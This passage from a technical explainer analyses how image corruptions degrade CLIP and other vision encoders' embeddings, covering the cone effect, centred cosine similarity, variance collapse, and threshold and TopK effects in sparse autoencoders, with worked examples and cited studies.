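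How much protection this offers depends on the size of the margins, and CLIP's margins can be very small in cosine terms. During training, CLIP divides its cosines by a learned constant called the temperature. The final value was 1/100, according to Liang and colleagues, so the class scores, or logits, are the cosines multiplied by 100. If an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a cockatoo" and 0.23 with "a photo of an egret", the logits are 25 and 23. A lead of two logits gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so with only these two classes, a cosine difference of 0.02 is enough for CLIP to assign the cockatoo a probability of 88%.

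Applying the guarantee to this example also requires the distance between the two text embeddings. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between the embeddings of different captions, which corresponds to a distance of 0.99. At this distance, the guarantee covers a margin of 0.02 only if the clean and corrupted image embeddings have a cosine above 0.9998. At a cosine of 0.95, the margin would have to be 0.31, or 31 logits, and at 0.72 it would have to be 0.74, or 74 logits. Sentences that differ only in the class name are probably closer together than random captions, which lowers the required margin but also the margins likely to occur, because similar sentences get similar scores. The guarantee is correct, but it covers almost no likely margins at the cosines measured under severe corruption.

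An embedding that fails the condition may still give the same answer, because the bound describes the worst case, in which the whole displacement points from one class towards another. Fog and noise are not optimised to produce that displacement. If the added direction n is random, its dot product with any fixed direction in 512 dimensions is typically about 0.044. At a cosine of 0.72, the margin of 0.02 shrinks to 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.014, and the random part typically adds or subtracts 0.69 × 0.044 × 0.99 = 0.03. The egret's score then exceeds the cockatoo's in about a third of cases, compared with about 8% at a cosine of 0.95. A moderate-looking displacement can therefore change a fairly confident CLIP decision even when no attacker chooses its direction. This calculation is rough, since real corruptions need not behave like random directions, and a head trained on labelled images has different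 weights and margins.

### Why unrelated images have similar embeddings

Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with cosines that average 0 and rarely fall outside the range from -0.13 to 0.13. Embeddings of unrelated photographs usually have much higher cosines. Liang and colleagues computed the cosine for every pair of 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. With CLIP's vision transformer, the kind of image encoder in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. With ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, the average was 0.56 and the lowest was 0.23. Liang and colleagues call this the cone effect, because all the embeddings point into a narrow cone around a common direction.

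The cone exists before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine between embeddings was 0.99, higher than in any of the trained networks, and the effect appeared even when the inputs were pure noise. To find the cause, Liang and colleagues compared small random-weight networks with and without non-linear functions, such as ReLU, between the layers. The linear networks showed little cone effect. With non-linear functions, the average cosine rose quickly with depth, and it reached 0.99 after just two layers with a sigmoid, a function whose output is always positive.

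They also proved a theorem about a single layer that computes ReLU(Wx + b), where the entries of W and b are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and d is the number of outputs. Take two fixed inputs, u and v, with u being r times as long as v. If

cos(u, v) < 1 / (½ (r + 1/r))

then the two outputs have a higher cosine than the two inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − O(1/d). In other words, the chance of an exception shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d as the layer gets wider. For inputs of equal length, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition only excludes vectors that point in exactly the same direction. If one input is twice as long as the other, their cosine has to be below 0.8. The condition is there because of the bias. Adding the same b to a long vector and a short one turns the short one more, which can push two nearly parallel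 vectors slightly apart.

A two-dimensional example shows how ReLU can raise cosine similarity. The vectors (2, −1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 2 − 2 = 0, so their cosine is 0. ReLU turns the first into (2, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, which raises their cosine to 0.45. Only coordinates where the two vectors have opposite signs lower the dot product, and ReLU sets the negative entry in each of those coordinates to zero.

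The theorem covers random layers, so it helps to explain why a cone exists but can't predict how narrow it will be after training. The width varies a good deal between trained encoders. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Prasse, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) compared several on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. It found a narrow cone in both CLIP encoders and in DINOv2, but not in ConvNeXt V2 or in a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The ResNet-50 result is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.56 that Liang and colleagues found for the smaller ResNet-18. The two studies used different images and different trained weights, so the baseline similarity, which is the average cosine between unrelated inputs, has to be measured for the encoder and kind of images in question.

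The figure for CLIP on COCO has good independent support. For a large set of vectors of length 1 with mean μ, the average cosine over all pairs is

b = μ·μ = ‖μ‖²

because averaging x_i·x_j over both images replaces each of them with the mean. A baseline of 0.47 therefore means that about 47% of an embedding's squared length is common to all the images. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined COCO embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1, and found that the mean was 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it. The common share of the squared length is then 0.94² / (1 + 0.94²), which is also 0.47.

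Levi and Gilboa also found that the baseline differs from image to image. An image's average cosine with all other images is almost exactly proportional to its cosine with the mean embedding (the correlation on COCO was 0.9998), and images with common content lie closer to the mean. A cosine of 0.72 between an image and its corrupted copy is therefore less impressive for a typical street scene than for a very unusual photograph.

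### Subtracting the common part

If all embeddings share a large component, one can remove it and compare what is left. Split the clean and corrupted embeddings into the mean and the part specific to the image:

x = μ + p and x′ = μ + p′

Assume that p and p′ are at right angles to μ. Since x and x′ have length 1 and μ has the squared length b, p and p′ each have the squared length 1 − b. Multiplying out the dot product gives

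c = x·x′ = b + p·p′

so p·p′ = c − b. Dividing by the lengths of p and p′ gives the centred cosine similarity:

c_centred = (c − b) / (1 − b)

This measure is 1 for an unchanged embedding and 0 for a corrupted copy that is no more similar to its original than an unrelated image is. Anyone who has the embeddings can also subtract the mean from each and compute the cosine directly, without assuming right angles. Bhalla and colleagues centre CLIP's image embeddings this way, using a mean estimated on COCO, before decomposing them into concepts.

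With b = 0.47, the ImageNet average of 0.72 corresponds to a cosine of 0.25/0.53 = 0.47 between the image-specific parts, and the 0.59 for severe Gaussian noise corresponds to 0.12/0.53 = 0.23. The angles between the image-specific parts are therefore about 62 and 77 degrees, compared with 44 and 54 degrees for the whole embeddings. Patch masking had the highest cosine of the ten corruptions at severity 5 (0.81), which corresponds to 0.64 for the image-specific parts.

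For the worst corruptions, these values make it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the embedding keeps most of its direction. Under severe Gaussian noise, most of the remaining similarity is what any two photographs would share. The image-specific part has not disappeared, though, since DCBM's 5% accuracy under this noise is still fifty times the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes.

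### Higher baselines on narrower datasets

The value of 0.47 comes from COCO, and using it for ImageNet assumes that ImageNet photographs are about as varied. That is plausible for a collection with 1,000 classes, but much less so for CUB, where every picture shows a bird. CIFAR-10 probably has a higher baseline too, since it has only ten classes and its tiny pictures look alike because they lack detail.

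The baseline can be high for medical images. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding for eight datasets, and squaring that length gives the baseline. The table lists the baselines for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which divides an image into larger patches than the ViT-B/16 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The last column gives the result of the centring formula for a corrupted copy whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.95.

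| Dataset | Images | Baseline | Centred value of a 0.95 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | Pictures from news posts | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| COCO-QA | Everyday scenes | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Recipes5k | Food | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DAQUAR | Indoor scenes | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest x-rays | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| BRSET | Retinas | 0.97 | −0.80 |

The COCO-QA value is consistent with the 0.47 from Liang and colleagues. On BRSET, two different retinal photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.97, so a corrupted copy at 0.95 would be less similar to its original than another photograph in the dataset typically is. Someone who knew only the 0.95 figure would probably call the embedding stable.

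Restrepo and colleagues attribute the high values to the low visual and semantic variety of medical images. The baseline also depends on the encoder. On BRSET, it is 0.96 for the general-purpose encoder SigLIP but only 0.53 for MedSigLIP, a medical version. Medical training does not always produce such a low baseline, since BioMedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, has one of 0.93.

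Embeddings of non-medical images can also lie close together. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared pictures that each contained a different letter or digit, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.713 in a CLIP encoder and 0.877 in DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. In that CLIP encoder, pictures of two different characters were on average about as similar as an ImageNet photograph and its severely corrupted copy were in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

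For CUB, the result depends considerably on the baseline. The average cosine at severity 5 was 0.73, which gives a centred value of 0.49 with the COCO baseline, 0.21 with the Recipes5k baseline and a slightly negative value with the DAQUAR baseline. CIFAR-10's apparently high average of 0.85 becomes 0.72, 0.56 or 0.42 with the same three baselines. These values are only illustrations, because neither food nor indoor scenes are a good substitute for birds or tiny images.

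In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, the same average cosine accompanied very different drops in accuracy on different datasets. Structured dropout produced an average cosine of 0.81 on ImageNet and CUB at severity 4 and on CIFAR-10 at severity 5. DCBM's accuracy fell from 70% to 46% on ImageNet, from 76% to 31% on CUB and from 95% to 23% on CIFAR-10. Higher baselines on the narrower datasets would fit this pattern, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the datasets also differ in how far apart their classes are and in how the head uses the concepts.

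### When corruption moves the mean

The centring formula also assumes that clean and corrupted images have the same mean embedding, and there is good evidence that they don't. Bao, Deng and He (2025) found in *Mint* that CLIP's embeddings of different images become more similar to one another as corruption gets more severe, whether or not the images belong to the same class. In their theoretical account, the encoder represents the corruption itself, so all foggy images, for example, share a "fog" component. The corrupted images then have their own mean, μ′, and a higher baseline.

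Repeating the derivation with separate means gives

c_centred = (c − k) / √((1 − b)(1 − b′))

where b′ is the baseline among corrupted images and k = μ·μ′ is the average cosine between a clean image and the corrupted copy of a different image. The simpler formula is the special case in which b, b′ and k are equal.

The correction can raise or lower the centred value. Suppose that b is 0.47 and that corruption raises the baseline to b′ = 0.60. A cosine of 0.72 then has a centred value of 0.59 if k is 0.45, or 0.43 if k is 0.52. The simpler formula gave 0.47, so the ImageNet estimates could be somewhat too low or too high even if the COCO baseline is right for clean ImageNet photographs.

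A shift of the mean also affects a classifier differently from a loss of image-specific content. When every embedding moves by the same vector, μ′ − μ, the differences between embeddings don't change, and new offsets in the head would be enough to correct the scores. If the head is frozen, the shift adds v_A·(μ′ − μ) to the score of class A for every image, which favours some classes regardless of what the images show.

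## How corruption weakens class information inside the embedding

Bao and colleagues found that classes in CLIP's embedding space draw closer together as corruption gets more severe, and that the remaining separation closely predicts CLIP's accuracy. Moving every embedding by the same vector would not have this effect, because the distances between classes would stay the same. This variance collapse, as they call it, helps to explain how an embedding can keep much of its direction while its class information weakens. Weaker class information does not by itself produce a wrong answer, because shrinking all the class scores by the same factor leaves the same class with the highest score.

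### Variance between and within classes

Write x̄ for the mean embedding of a whole test set and x̄_c for the mean embedding of class c. The inter-class variance is the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean:

V_inter = (1/C) Σ_c ‖x̄_c − x̄‖²

where C is the number of classes. The intra-class variance measures how widely the images of a class scatter around their own mean:

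V_intra = (1/C) Σ_c (average of ‖x − x̄_c‖² over the images in class c)

Classification is easiest when V_inter is large and V_intra is small, as when the cat pictures lie in one tight group and the dog pictures lie in another far away.

The two add up to the total variance, which is the average squared distance of the embeddings from x̄ when every class counts equally. For embeddings of length 1 and classes of equal size, this gives

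V_inter + V_intra = 1 − ‖x̄‖² = 1 − b

where b is the baseline similarity. So when corruption makes unrelated images more similar, the total variance has to fall. The baseline alone doesn't reveal whether the loss comes from differences between the classes or from differences within them.

### Measurements on CLIP

Bao and colleagues computed both variances on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a dataset of very small photographs in 100 classes. They used the 75 standard corruptions plus the clean images, for 76 settings in total. Both variances fell as severity increased for every type of corruption. Across the 76 settings, inter-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP. They repeated the analysis on two other datasets with other sizes of CLIP. The severity 5 accuracies in the table are averages over the 15 corruption types.

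| Dataset | CLIP encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at severity 5 | Correlation of accuracy with V_inter | With V_intra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/32 | 88.3% | 59.0% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16 | 68.4% | 35.8% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-L/14 | 73.0% | 39.6% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Some of this correlation is unavoidable because accuracy falls as severity rises, so any quantity that also falls with severity will correlate with accuracy. This probably explains much of the correlation for intra-class variance, which has the opposite sign from the expected one. Tighter classes should be easier to tell apart, but here they go with lower accuracy because the whole cloud of embeddings is contracting. The more informative result is that inter-class variance has the higher correlation on all three datasets.

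Earlier work on ordinary image classifiers is consistent with this. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) proposes estimating a classifier's accuracy on shifted data with a score based on the dispersion between classes. In a test with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, how tightly each class clustered was largely unrelated to the error.

Bao and colleagues also built an adaptation method, Mint, which adjusts the encoder to increase an estimate of inter-class variance, and accuracy rose on all three datasets. This result supports a causal link between the contraction and the errors more strongly than the correlation alone does, but it isn't conclusive because Mint also changes the text embeddings that serve as the classifier's weights.

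### A model with four components

To explain the contraction, Bao and colleagues analyse a simplified encoder with two equally common classes. Just before the final rescaling, it represents each image as a vector v with four parts, each in its own set of coordinates:

- The class part is μ for images of one class and −μ for images of the other. (In the previous section, μ stood for the mean embedding.)
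- The irrelevant part covers content such as the background. It has d_irr entries, each randomly +1 or −1.
- The structured shift is sδ, where s is the severity. It is the same for every image and represents, for example, the general look of fog.
- The unstructured noise differs from image to image. It has d_noise entries, each randomly +s or −s.

The encoder then divides v by its length, as CLIP does. The squared length of v is ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²d_noise for every image, so the division scales every v by the same factor.

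The variances follow from averaging. Over many images of one class, the irrelevant part and the noise cancel out, which leaves a class mean made up of ±μ and sδ. Averaging the two classes cancels μ as well and leaves only sδ. The distance from a class mean to the overall mean therefore depends on μ alone, apart from the division by the length. As the number of images grows, the variances approach the values in the paper's Theorem 3.1:

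V_inter = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²d_noise)

V_intra = (d_irr + s²d_noise) / (‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²d_noise)

Inter-class variance always falls as s increases, because its numerator stays the same while its denominator grows. The class part does not change, but it makes up a smaller share of a vector whose length the encoder fixes at 1.

Intra-class variance can move either way, since noise adds to its numerator too. It falls if

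‖δ‖ > √(d_noise / d_irr) ‖μ‖

and stays constant if the two sides are equal. In words, the shift that all images share has to be large enough to outweigh the noise that makes them differ. Since Bao and colleagues saw intra-class variance fall under every corruption, they infer that common corruptions produce large structured shifts in CLIP. There is some outside support for this. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ramos and colleagues, who found that visual features systematically encode how a camera or a program has processed an image, and that these traces can dominate predictions about what the image shows.

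### A worked example

Suppose ‖μ‖² = 10, d_irr = 30, ‖δ‖² = 20 and d_noise = 5. On clean images, s is 0 and the squared length of v is 10 + 30 = 40, so the inter-class variance is 10/40 = 0.25. At s = 1, the squared length is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65 and the inter-class variance is 10/65 = 0.154. The intra-class variance also falls, from 30/40 = 0.75 to 35/65 = 0.54, because ‖δ‖² is well above the required (5/30) × 10 = 1.7.

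The cosine similarity between an image and its corrupted copy is also easy to find. The clean vector has zeros where the corrupted one has its shift and noise, so their dot product is 40, and

cos = 40 / (√40 √65) = √(40/65) = 0.78

| Severity s | V_inter | V_intra | Baseline | Cosine with the clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
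| 2 | 0.071 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

At s = 1, the embedding has lost 38% of its inter-class variance, although its cosine is still fairly high at 0.78. In this model, the surviving share of inter-class variance, 40/65, is exactly the square of the cosine. The same rule applies if the embeddings of all images, clean or corrupted, also share a constant part, as CLIP's do.

If the severity-5 corruptions that Zhang and colleagues applied to ImageNet fit the model, their cosines of 0.59 to 0.81 would mean that about 35% to 66% of the inter-class variance survives. These rough figures may be too high, because the model treats corruption only as an addition to the representation. A blur that wipes out the pattern on a bird's wing would also shrink μ, so the loss would be greater than the one calculated from the cosine.

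### Why shrinkage alone cannot change the answer

A linear readout without biases gives class A the score v_A·x. If corruption multiplies x by 0.78, it multiplies every score by 0.78, so the highest score stays the highest. In the earlier example with logits of 25 for "cockatoo" and 23 for "egret", multiplying by 0.78 gives about 19.5 and 17.9. The probability of "cockatoo" falls from 88% to 83%, but the answer is the same.

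In the four-part model, accuracy would also be the same at every severity, however far the inter-class variance fell, as long as the readout puts no weight on the shift and noise coordinates. Variance collapse in the strict sense, where the class part makes up a smaller share of the vector, therefore can't account for CLIP's fall from 68.4% to 35.8% on CIFAR-100-C. For accuracy to fall, something has to push the scores of different classes in different directions.

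The structured shift can lower accuracy without changing the inter-class variance if it projects onto the readout. In the two-class model, the prediction depends on the sign of (t₁ − t₀)·x, where t₀ and t₁ are the text embeddings of the classes. Ignore the irrelevant part and the noise, and suppose that, before the embedding is divided by its length, the class part contributes +2 to this dot product for images of class 1 and −2 for images of class 0. If the shift contributes nothing, every answer is correct. If it contributes +3, the totals are +5 and +1, so the model assigns every image to class 1 and accuracy drops to 50%. With the numbers of the worked example, the inter-class variance is 0.154 in both cases.

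Unstructured noise affects each image's embedding differently, so it can reverse the answer for one photograph of a cockatoo and not for the next. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes NEO, an adaptation method that subtracts the mean of the corrupted embeddings. This subtraction removes a shift that all images share, but it can't remove noise that differs from image to image.

Noise also reduces the separation of the classes relative to their spread, which the structured shift does not. Dividing one formula of the theorem by the other gives

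V_inter / V_intra = ‖μ‖² / (d_irr + s²d_noise)

and δ has disappeared. In the worked example, this ratio only falls from 0.33 to 0.29, although the inter-class variance itself falls by more than a third. Most of the collapse in the example is a change of scale. If the same is true of real corruptions, much of the class information should still be in the embedding, and a readout fitted to corrupted images could recover it.

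Shrinking an embedding can also cause a wrong answer when classes have biases, because the biases do not shrink with it. Suppose class A scores 0.30 with no bias, while class B scores 0.27, of which 0.17 is bias. Shrinking the embedding to 78% lowers A to 0.234 but B only to 0.248, so B wins. A feature with a threshold can likewise drop to zero when its input shrinks. Zero-shot CLIP has neither biases nor thresholds, so its losses must come from shift, noise or damage to the class part. The concept models of Zhang and colleagues have constant offsets, so even uniform shrinkage can matter for them.

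Researchers have described the harmful part of the change as misalignment. Towards the end of training, an ordinary classifier's embeddings move close to the weight vectors of their classes. According to *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), embeddings of shifted images drift further from these weight vectors as the shift becomes more severe. Some of this drift may be harmless, because the classifier's answer changes only if the embedding moves closer to a wrong class's weights than to the right one's. In the worked example, the cosine between an embedding and its own class direction falls from √(10/40) = 0.50 to √(10/65) = 0.39, which counts as misalignment even if the readout ignores the shift and the noise.

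### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, described a related contraction in networks trained on labelled data. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs became more alike and approached a fixed value, often close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards 10% for each. The trend appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with three training losses.

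Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of several image classifiers. In the later layers, the weights respond mainly to a few directions. Representations of clean images lie largely along these directions, but those of rotated or noisy images do so less, so the layer responds to them more weakly. This weakening accumulates from layer to layer while the biases stay the same, so the biases account for more and more of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the representation in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases to act, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found similar trends in networks with and without the usual normalisation layers, and proved a version of the weakening for deep ReLU networks in a simplified setting.

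This differs from variance collapse in where the shrinkage takes place. In the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, the representation itself gets shorter. CLIP rescales its embeddings to length 1, which hides any loss of length at that point. The class part shrinks because the shift and the noise take up more of the fixed length. In both cases, the class signal weakens relative to a component that is the same for every image (the biases in Kang and colleagues' networks, the common shift in CLIP).

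Drifting towards a constant prediction explains a loss of confidence better than a loss of accuracy. If the constant gives ten classes 10% each, moving part of the way towards it makes the prediction less certain but need not change which class is ranked highest. The drift can even be useful when it leads a network to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5. As the noise increased, the network's predictions drifted towards these averages, so it abstained more often.

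Some corruptions lengthen the representation instead of shortening it. Kang and colleagues tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph of their face. Gaussian blur shortened the representations and moved the outputs towards the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, lengthened the representations and moved the outputs away from the constant. The networks guessed higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because they had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this is a clear case of noise that projects onto the readout, since it imitates the feature the network measures. Adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits also lengthened the representations, which is less surprising because an attacker chooses them to affect the output.

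### Do the classes merge or break apart?

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, report a result that seems to contradict variance collapse. They examined a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and concluded that its classes break into fragments instead of merging. They took 200 test images, 20 from each class, and computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of representations in the encoder's last layer. They then linked all pairs closer than a threshold. Images connected by a chain of links form a cluster, so raising the threshold merges clusters until only one is left.

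The table shows part of their results, averaged over three samples of images. Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster. The table also gives the share of a class's images that lie in its largest cluster, averaged over the classes.

| Corruption | Severity | Clusters | Share of class in largest cluster | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 96% |
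| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68% |
| Motion blur | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Fog | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 76% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80% |

The increase in the number of clusters is too large to be an accident of sampling, since the count ranged from 18 to 52 in a separate check with ten samples of clean images. The high purity is much weaker evidence that the classes stay apart. Athreya and Rosen prove that purity reaches 1 when every image is its own cluster, even if the representation contains no class structure. With 128 clusters for 200 images, purity can't be lower than 128/200 = 0.64, because each cluster has at least one image of its majority class.

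In other experiments in the same paper, corruption made classes merge. When Athreya and Rosen replaced 10% of the pixels with black or white ones, the transformer's accuracy fell to 62%, and most classes merged into a few large clusters at much lower thresholds than on clean images. Milder Gaussian noise also made the classes merge at lower thresholds. In a ResNet-50, the black and white pixels almost completely destroyed the cluster structure and reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing.

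The choice of threshold can decide which of the two patterns appears. In the worked example, the average cosine distance between two clean images is 0.75 within a class and 1.25 between classes. At s = 1, these distances shrink to 0.54 and 0.85, so a threshold of 1 separates the classes on clean images but joins them on corrupted ones. Lowering the threshold to keep the corrupted classes apart leaves more images of the same class unlinked, because real distances vary around their averages, and the classes then seem to shatter.

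The corruption test's values for clean images are identical to those Athreya and Rosen report elsewhere for a threshold chosen using the true labels. They chose that threshold with a score that weights purity at 0.7 and the largest-cluster share at 0.3. If they chose the thresholds for corrupted images in the same way, the procedure favoured small, pure clusters, and the classes moving closer together could partly explain the fragments.

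The encoders also differ. Bao and colleagues studied CLIP, whose embeddings keep much content unrelated to any particular set of classes, whereas Athreya and Rosen had fine-tuned their transformer on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which tends to pull the images of each class into a tight group. In the four-part model, such a fine-tuned encoder has a small d_irr. With d_irr = 2 instead of 30 and the other numbers unchanged, the condition for falling intra-class variance fails, because ‖δ‖² would have to exceed 25 and is only 20. The inter-class variance then falls from 0.83 to 0.27, while the intra-class variance rises slightly, from 0.17 to 0.19. Under the theorem, a fine-tuned encoder's classes can therefore move closer together while each spreads out.

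The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict, but nobody has tested them against each other. A direct test would require measuring both variances in the fine-tuned transformer and counting clusters in both encoders at a threshold fixed on clean images.

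## How thresholds, rankings and rescaling switch features off

Class information usually weakens gradually as corruption gets more severe, but a feature computed from the embedding can switch off abruptly. Thresholds and top-k selection can remove a feature completely after only a slight fall in its projection. Softmax and standardisation change the size of the fall relative to other features, and the head's weighted sum determines how much the fall affects the decision. Many features can therefore change or switch off while the decision stays the same.

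### Fixed thresholds

A feature with direction w has the projection p = w·x. With ReLU, the feature is active when p exceeds a threshold τ, the negative of the bias, and its activation is then p − τ. JumpReLU, which some sparse autoencoders use instead, outputs p itself above the threshold and zero below it.

Suppose the projection p is 0.30, the threshold is 0.25, and corruption lowers p to 0.24. The ReLU activation falls from 0.05 to 0, and the JumpReLU activation falls from 0.30 to 0. A 20% drop in the projection has switched the feature off in both cases.

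The embedding's direction hardly changes. If nothing else moves, the clean and corrupted embeddings are

x = 0.30 w + r and x′ = 0.24 w + r

where r is at right angles to w and has the squared length 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Their dot product is 0.072 + 0.91 = 0.982, and x′ has the length √(0.0576 + 0.91) = 0.984, so

cos(x, x′) = 0.982 / 0.984 = 0.998

which is an angle of about 3 degrees. Scaling x′ back to length 1, as CLIP does, raises the projection only to 0.244, so the feature stays off.

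ReLU also magnifies relative changes that don't cross the threshold. If the projection falls by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.27, the activation falls by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02. The magnification factor is p/(p − τ), which is 6 here but only 1.7 for a strong feature with a projection of 0.60. JumpReLU doesn't magnify changes above the threshold, but when a feature crosses it and switches off, the class score loses a contribution of at least τ times the feature's weight in one step. A ReLU feature fades to almost nothing before it switches off.

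Thresholds can also protect a classifier from noise. If noise moves a feature from 0.10 to 0.15, both below the threshold, the output stays at zero and none of that noise reaches the head. In a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of units, almost all are inactive on any one image, so the thresholds block a lot of noise.

### The probability of switching off

Suppose that corruption multiplies a projection by α and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. An active feature then switches off with probability

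Φ((τ − αp)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.30, τ = 0.25 and s = 0.03, the probability is 5% if the projection doesn't shrink at all (α = 1), 25% if it shrinks by a tenth, and 63% if it shrinks by a fifth. Doubling the noise without any shrinkage raises the 5% to 20%.

The formula can also be written in terms of the cosine. If an embedding has cosine c with its clean version, each projection equals c times its clean value plus √(1 − c²) times the projection of the added direction. If that direction is random in 512 dimensions, then α = c and s = √(1 − c²)/√512. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three features with a threshold of 0.25.

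| Cosine | Noise s | Feature at 0.30 switches off | Feature at 0.40 switches off | Feature at 0.24 switches on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.019 | 15% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 0.023 | 41% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 0.031 | 87% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.59 | 0.036 | 98% | 65% | 0.1% |

At a cosine of 0.72, the average for severe corruption on ImageNet, the feature at 0.30 nearly always switches off and the one at 0.40 usually stays on. Few new features switch on, because shrinkage moves positive projections that were already below the threshold further from it. If the threshold were zero, only the noise could switch features on or off.

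These probabilities illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. They also leave out any shift that a corruption such as fog gives every image. If that shift changes a feature's projection by d, the probability becomes Φ((τ − αp − d)/s). At a cosine of 0.90, a shift of −0.03 raises the chance of losing a feature whose original projection was 0.30 from 15% to 70% in every foggy image. A shift of +0.03 would almost guarantee that the feature stays on, whether or not the image still shows what the feature normally responds to.

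### Selection and competition between features

TopK selection has no fixed threshold. The cutoff is the k-th largest projection on the image in question, so a feature can switch off because another one got stronger. Suppose that k is 3 and the four largest projections are 0.31, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26. If the 0.27 falls to 0.25, the feature at 0.26 takes its place. The same swap happens if the 0.27 doesn't change at all and the 0.26 rises to 0.28. (A vector-quantised codebook, which replaces an embedding with the nearest vector from a fixed list, makes a similar all-or-nothing choice.)

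Uniform shrinkage doesn't change which features TopK selects. Multiplying all four projections by 0.78 keeps the same three features active, though with lower values, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.25 would switch off all three. TopK is therefore less sensitive to a weakening of the whole signal, but small differences between features near the cutoff can change which ones it selects. Counting active features also doesn't reveal losses under TopK, because the count is always k.

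The CLIP autoencoder described earlier keeps 64 of 30,000 units active, so the 64th and 65th largest projections are probably very close, and swaps near the cutoff should be common. These swaps are the least harmful because they exchange the weakest active units, but an overlap score counts them the same as any other. Replacing one of the 64 units lowers the Jaccard overlap to 63/65, or 0.97, and replacing ten lowers it to 54/74, or 0.73, even if the 54 strongest haven't changed.

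Researchers had already noticed that sparse features can be unstable in sparse coding, an older method. It has no encoder that computes the features in one pass. For each image x, a program searches for the code r that minimises

½‖x − Dr‖² + λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + …)

where the columns of D are patterns called filters and λ sets the penalty for using them. Filters that resemble each other compete to account for the same pixels. Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, trained such a model on handwritten digits and measured how far the code moved for a tiny change in the image, relative to the size of that change. The codes were more sensitive to slight warping of a digit than to a step towards a different image, usually of another digit. The hidden layer of a network trained to recognise the digits had the opposite and more useful pattern.

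The explanation is geometric. Let d₁ and d₂ be two active filters of length 1 with the dot product o, and add ε(d₁ − d₂) to the image. The image moves by ε√(2 − 2o). The code gains ε on the first filter and loses ε on the second, so it moves by ε√2. The ratio of the two distances is

1 / √(1 − o)

which grows without limit as the filters become more alike. It is about 1.6 at an overlap of 0.6, close to the highest in Seung's example digit. Combinations of many filters can cancel far more completely than any pair, and for that digit the largest ratio was 6.33. The difference between two similar strokes looks much like one stroke moved slightly, which is why warping had such a strong effect.

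Sparse codes were least sensitive to random noise. The example digit had 784 pixels but only 122 active filters, so most of the noise lay in directions that no active filter covered. Nearest-neighbour classification was still worse with the codes than with the raw pixels. A linear classifier did better with the codes than with pixels when it had many labelled examples, but no better than with the output of a random network.

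This analysis doesn't carry over directly to modern sparse autoencoders. It assumes that no filter is exactly at its threshold, so it describes how activation moves between features that stay active, and it depends on a search that autoencoders don't perform. But it shows that the type of corruption matters as much as its size, because the same code changed little under noise but disproportionately under warping.

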